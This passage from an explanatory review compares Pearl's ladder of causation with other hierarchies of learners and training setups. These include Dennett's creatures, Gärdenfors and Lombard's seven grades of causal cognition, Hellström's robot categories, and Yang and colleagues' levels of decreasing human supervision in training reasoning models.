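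People and models that identified the right analogy tended to solve more puzzles. On puzzles about pulleys, Gemini identified the analogy every time and solved two thirds, while GPT never identified it and solved none. But the link is far from perfect, since a solver can see that a puzzle is about candles and still miscount the squares. Knowing the original case also matters. Only one of six students solved the puzzle based on Kepler's second law, which says that a planet's line to the sun sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

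In a further experiment, the same researchers had Gemini propose analogies and GPT turn them into programs, which they ran on the examples and revised. This method solved 9 of 17 puzzles, most of which had been chosen because models had rarely solved them directly. The result suggests that part of the models' earlier difficulty was finding the right analogy, as it is for people.

### Where structural causal models fit badly

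Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, ask why human causal knowledge transfers unusually well. One of their examples is a balloon falling on a porcupine. Few people have seen this happen, but almost anyone can predict that the balloon will pop. They know that needles pop balloons and that quills are like needles, so they can build a causal model on the spot for a situation they may never meet again. Similarly, someone who knows that fire burns and that a stove works by getting hot can predict what would happen if they touched the stove.

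Lange and Kording trace this ability to several habits. People group objects by their properties, so they can apply what they learn about cups to bowls. They consider only a few causes at a time and choose the level of detail that suits their goal. Someone planning a journey treats a bicycle as a means of transport and thinks about its chain only when it breaks. People also remain uncertain about their models and test them by acting.

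Structural causal models start from a fixed list of variables. A doctor or economist can usually provide that list, but a robot looking through a camera has to work out for itself what the variables are. The models also normally give each pair of variables one direction of influence. In a ring of standing dominoes, any domino can knock over either neighbour, so which one is the cause depends on where somebody pushes first. A modeller can get around this by giving every domino a separate variable for each moment, but the result is cumbersome, and people don't seem to think about dominoes that way.

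The most important conflict is between analogy and the common assumption that causal mechanisms are independent, meaning that learning about one gives no information about another. Someone who enters a dark room and finds an unfamiliar button on the wall will guess that it turns on the light, because switches do. That guess depends on similar objects having similar mechanisms. If the mechanisms were independent, knowing how switches work would not help the person predict what the button does.

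This is a problem for a popular way of learning structural causal models rather than for the models themselves. The definition of these models requires that one can change a mechanism without changing the others, so that pressing the button doesn't alter how switches work. It still allows someone to use what they know about switches to learn about buttons. A learner could start by assuming that similar objects probably have similar equations, and Lange and Kording cite work in which an assumption of this kind sped up learning.

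They also dispute the usual claim that rung 3 requires structural equations. In their view, Pearl's three steps work in any causal model with unobserved factors, even one that gives only probabilities for outcomes. For the patient who took the drug and recovered, this means drawing her recovery again at random, which gives the independent-scores answer of 0.62 rather than the no-harm answer of 0.40. But a new draw assumes that her severity is the only thing about her that carries over to the imagined case, which is as much a rung 3 assumption as the no-harm assumption.

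## Ladders that rank learners and not questions

Pearl's rungs are sets of questions, whereas continual learning, curiosity and analogy are things a learner does. Other researchers have built ladders that rank learners, or ways of training them, and these ladders need a slightly different test from Pearl's. On a ladder of learners, containment means that every learner with a higher ability also has the lower ones. Strictness means that some learners have the lower ability without the higher one.

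### Creatures that try and creatures that imagine

The philosopher Daniel Dennett ranked creatures by how they improve their behaviour. Darwinian creatures adapt only through natural selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error during their lives. Popperian creatures try out actions in their heads and discard the bad ones. Gregorian creatures use language and other social tools to benefit from what others have discovered.

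Dennett's ranking concerns how a creature gets an answer. For example, a Skinnerian animal tries to jump a gap to see whether it can, while a Popperian animal finds out by imagining the jump. Both answer the same rung 2 question. Pearl's shorthand for rung 3 is "imagining", but imagining a jump before making it is not a counterfactual in his sense, because nothing has happened yet that could have gone differently.

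Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, asks where evolution has the structure of a tower, in which every organism with the later ability also has the earlier one, except in species that have lost it. Godfrey-Smith discusses an extra stage, possibly before the Skinnerian one, for creatures that learn by classical conditioning, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food. These creatures learn which events go together, while Skinnerian creatures learn what their own actions do, so the two stages roughly match learning on rungs 1 and 2.

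The animal evidence fits a tower so far. In a 2013 review that Godfrey-Smith relies on, every animal known to learn by trial and error, such as bees, can also learn by classical conditioning. Wasps, spiders and a worm with 302 neurons have shown only classical conditioning. But it is hard to prove that an animal can't learn something, since experimenters may have used the wrong stimulus or left failures unpublished. Godfrey-Smith therefore treats these gaps as provisional.

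Machines need not follow the pattern, even if all animals do. Suppose a program chooses between two levers, tracks the average payout of each and usually pulls the one with the higher average. If a bell rings before every payout, the program never learns that the bell predicts money, because it has no input for sound. It learns by trial and error without classical conditioning, so it has skipped a stage.

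One could reply that the program has learned that pulling a certain lever predicts money. Some specialists describe trial-and-error learning in animals this way, as classical conditioning in which the predictor is the animal's experience of its own action. But that description leaves only one kind of learning, so the tower has one fewer level.

### Seven grades of causal cognition

*Causal Cognition, Force Dynamics and Early Hunting Technologies* (Gärdenfors and Lombard, 2018) ranks seven ways of understanding causes to model how human thinking evolved.

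| Grade | What the individual understands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its own actions have effects | A baby kicks and feels its foot move |
| 2 | Another individual's actions have effects, as its own do | Two puppies take turns attacking each other in play |
| 3 | Desires and beliefs cause others of its species to act | Someone follows a friend's gaze to see what is there |
| 4 | Someone who is absent caused what is visible now | Tracks in the snow mean that somebody came to the house |
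| 5 | Other species also act and have states of mind | Blood in an antelope's tracks means that it is hurt |
| 6 | Lifeless things cause events | Wind makes an apple fall |
| 7 | Causal knowledge from one field applies in another | Tying a stone tip to a spear suggests how to make a snare |

The grades run from the effects of one's own body to causes further and further from it. In earlier work, Gärdenfors and Lombard concluded that other animals manage grade 2, do less well than humans on grade 3 and are very limited on grade 4.

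Hunting tools illustrate the higher grades. A hunter who thrusts a spear feels its effect directly in the arm. Chimpanzees also thrust sharpened sticks at their prey. A hunter who throws a spear has to infer its effect from the animal's behavior, and Gärdenfors and Lombard place this inference at grade 6.

The grades don't follow the order of Pearl's rungs. A baby at grade 1 learns the results of its own actions, which is rung 2 knowledge. At grade 4, the question is how likely it is that somebody came, given the tracks. This is a rung 1 question, because anyone who has often seen people leave tracks can answer it from those observations. According to Gärdenfors and Lombard, grade 4 is harder because one has to keep the tracks and the imagined visitor in mind at the same time, but Pearl's ladder doesn't measure such demands on memory and imagination.

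Grade 7 is close to analogical reasoning. It partly satisfies containment, because someone must know about fastening things before they can apply that knowledge to a new field. But it doesn't require understanding what an antelope feels, so it doesn't contain grade 5.

Gärdenfors and Lombard hold that the simpler grades support the more complex ones, but they don't claim that evolution followed a single line. Machines can skip grades. *The relevance of causation in robotics* (Hellström, 2021) describes a humanoid robot that experimented with objects and water and learned that an object's colour doesn't affect how much water it displaces. This is grade 6 knowledge about lifeless things, and the robot didn't need to understand anyone's desires (grade 3) to acquire it.

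### Eight categories for robots

Hellström used the seven grades as a model for eight categories of causal cognition in robots, which fall into three groups.

- **Learning causes (categories 1 to 3).** A robot learns how its motor commands move its body, how its movements affect the world, and how other things in the world affect one another, such as ice making people slip.
- **Inferring causes in people (categories 4 to 6).** A robot works out what forces lie behind a person's movement, what the person intends, and what the person did earlier. For example, an empty juice bottle on the counter suggests that somebody drank the juice.
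- **Deciding how to act (categories 7 and 8).** A robot plans, with more or less sophisticated use of causal reasoning.

Cibula, Kerzel and Farkaš (2024), in *Learning Low-Level Causal Relations using a Simulated Robotic Arm*, tested the first two categories. In one experiment, a simulated arm made 500,000 random movements, and a neural network learned to predict where its tip would end up, with an average error of 6.9 millimetres. In another, the arm could also pick up a cube with a magnet, carry it and drop it. Cibula and colleagues describe what the arm learned in the second experiment as a superset of what it learned in the first. Category 2 included category 1 only because the experimenters trained the second network to predict the positions of both the arm and the cube, while the first network predicted only the arm's.

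A robot can plan (category 7) without being able to learn the causal facts its plan relies on (categories 1 to 3). Hellström's example is a robot that drives into a door, which swings open and makes the people in the room turn round. To plan this, the robot needs to know how to drive forward (category 1), what happens to a door when something hits it (category 2) and how people react when a door opens (category 3). A programmer can write all three facts into the robot before it is switched on. In one project that Hellström reviews, a team of cleaning robots planned with causal laws that people had written in a formal language.

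A system that learns from people can also get the direction of causation wrong. Hellström describes a self-driving car that uses a camera inside the car to learn when to brake by imitating a human driver. If the camera can see the lamp that lights up whenever the driver brakes, the car may learn to brake when the lamp is on. Hellström discusses this kind of learning under category 5, reading a person's intentions, but the car has learned only an association.

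*Estimating the Causal Impact of Social Navigation Signals in Corridor Scenarios* (2026) repeats Hellström's observation that most of the categories have little published work on them. It also points out that robotics suits causal research because a robot can be told to act differently, so its ordinary operation produces data about interventions.

### Stages of autonomous development

*Individual and Collective Autonomous Development* (Lippi, Mariani and colleagues, 2021) maps Pearl's rungs directly onto stages in a machine's development and compares these stages to learning a new video game. A player looks at the screen and the joystick (perception), presses buttons to see what they do (sense of agency), and works out how to win (goal-orientedness). The player also notices characters that somebody else controls (self and non-self) and starts to allow for what they will do (strategic thinking).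 In a game with several players, communication, coordination and shared rules follow.

Lippi and colleagues match perception with rung 1, the sense of agency and the recognition of others with rung 2, and goals, strategy and coordination with rung 3. In the order they present the five individual stages, the rungs run 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, so a player would reach counterfactuals, go back to interventions, and then return to counterfactuals.

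The mistake is probably placing goals on rung 3. In the paper's small experiment, smart devices in a two-room home tried out actions, built a causal model of each room and used the models to bring about conditions such as darkness. To make a room dark, the devices need to know what happens to the light if they close the window coverings and switch off the lamps, which is a rung 2 question. They don't need to answer a rung 3 question, such as whether the room would have been dark last night if somebody had switched off the lamps.

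A machine can also pursue a goal without a sense of agency. Suppose a device controls a lamp and a curtain and earns a point whenever the room is dark. By trial and error it learns to turn the lamp off and close the curtain. Closing the curtain also keeps the room warm, but the device doesn't learn this because its score doesn't depend on temperature. If the owner then wants a warm room, the device has to start learning again, whereas a device that had learned what its actions do to every sensor could close the curtain at once. Lippi and colleagues say most reinforcement learning systems resemble the first device. These systems therefore reach the third stage without the second.

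The later stages are optional too. Lippi and colleagues say agents don't strictly need communication, coordination or institutions to achieve complex goals together. They also expect agents to repeat the stages, as a player does at each new level of the game, so the stages are more like a cycle than a ladder.

### A ladder of receding supervision

The ladders so far rank what a learner can do. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks training arrangements by how much work people must keep doing while a model learns. Large reasoning models are language models that work through a problem at length before answering. An arrangement's place on the ladder depends on where the feedback comes from and on who sets the tasks and builds the environments in which the model practises.

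| Level | Where feedback comes from | Who sets the tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | A human answer or judgement for each task | People | DeepSeek-R1 compares its answers to maths problems with known solutions |
| L1 | A reusable judge that applies human standards | People | In DeepSeekMath V2, a trained verifier grades proofs for correctness and rigour |
| L2 | The model's own agreement or confidence, a stored reference, or the outcome in an environment | Mostly people | In TTRL, the most common of the model's own answers counts as correct |
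| L3 | Usually automatic | Largely automatic, within goals that people set | In Agent World Model, language models write databases, tools and tasks for an agent to practise on |
| L4 | Feedback that improves along with the model | The training loop itself | An ideal; Agent-World, which finds an agent's weaknesses and writes tasks to fix them, comes close |

Each step up the ladder replaces human work with a new source of error. Suppose a model at L2 is asked ten times what share of the 1,000 patients would recover if everyone got the drug. It gives the raw recovery rate of 0.50 six times and the correct 0.65 four times. Because 0.50 is the majority answer, training rewards the six wrong attempts and makes the model more likely to ignore the confounder next time. Yang and colleagues report that models trained this way can improve at first and then collapse.

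At L3, the problem is choosing good tasks. One method uses two roles, a proposer that writes questions and a solver that tries to answer them. If the solver gets a question right with probability p, the proposer earns

r = p(1 − p)

The reward is zero for a question that the solver always gets right or always gets wrong, 0.09 for one it gets right 90% of the time, and 0.25, the maximum, for one it gets right half the time. This reward has the same weakness as a reward for prediction error, since it would stay at 0.25 forever for a yes-or-no question that the solver can only guess at.

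An older method called PAIRED avoids this by using two learners. Its reward is the stronger learner's score minus the score of the learner in training. If both can only guess, they do equally well on average and the reward is zero. If the stronger learner succeeds 80% of the time and the other 30%, the reward is 0.5.

Curiosity also appears at L3, as one way to create tasks. A system called CuES explores a new environment and turns what it finds into tasks. Yang and colleagues note that curiosity can conflict with the confidence rewards of L2, because those rewards make a model concentrate on what it already finds likely, while curiosity leads it to explore the unfamiliar.

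The ladder fails the test for skipping. Suppose a medical model writes its own practice cases, choosing ones it gets right about half the time, and doctors mark every answer. Its tasks are at L3 and its feedback is at L0, so it has skipped L1 and L2. It also needs as much marking as an ordinary L0 system, although people no longer write the cases. A real system, SCOPE, comes close. One copy of a model writes questions from documents, and another grades the answers against a list of criteria, much like the feedback at L1.

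A higher level also doesn't contain the lower ones. A person can judge a short story, but no test can check it, and ten different stories have no majority answer. Some kinds of training that work at L0 are therefore unreliable or impossible at L2. L1 does often depend on L0, because many L1 judges are models that learned from human preferences, which are L0 data.

Feedback and tasks vary separately, so the arrangement is a grid with a diagonal path across it, much like the map that Berrevoets and colleagues proposed in place of Pearl's ladder. Yang and colleagues say that their levels classify sources of supervision and don't measure a model's capability or reliability. Within those limits, their ladder is useful because it shows which part of training people no longer check.

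The levels also don't show which of Pearl's rungs a learner has reached. A program that tries out treatments in a simulated ward learns the effects of interventions in that simulation, whether doctors or a language model wrote the simulation. If a language model wrote it and got a drug's effect wrong, the program will learn a rung 2 answer that is true in the simulation but false for real patients.

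### Ladders side by side

In *The quest for a universal theory of intelligence*, Hoffmann (2022) reviews a cognitive ladder, a ladder of prediction and Pearl's ladder of causation in a chapter on earlier ways of framing intelligence. Hoffmann then develops a separate theory centred on causal learning, meant to cover people, animals and machines.

In *How to Make Sense of the I in AI*, Hoffmann (2022) lists questions that a theory of intelligence should answer, including why a toaster is less intelligent than a dog and whether AlphaGo would beat a professor at chess. The dog and the toaster are easy to rank, but AlphaGo and the professor are harder. AlphaGo would win at Go, but it was never built to play chess, which the professor can learn. Neither has all the abilities of the other, so a ladder of learners cannot rank one above the other.

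Nobody appears to have published a numbered ladder with few-shot continual learning, curiosity and analogical reasoning as its rungs. Researchers proposed these abilities separately, for different purposes. The closest match is the seven grades, which have something like analogy at the top but don't include curiosity or continual learning.

The three abilities would also be hard to rank, because each can occur without the others. Irie and Lake's networks don't need curiosity, because people choose their examples. A robot can seek learning progress and still forget its old skills. GPT-5.4 solved letter-string analogies without changing its weights or choosing its problems.
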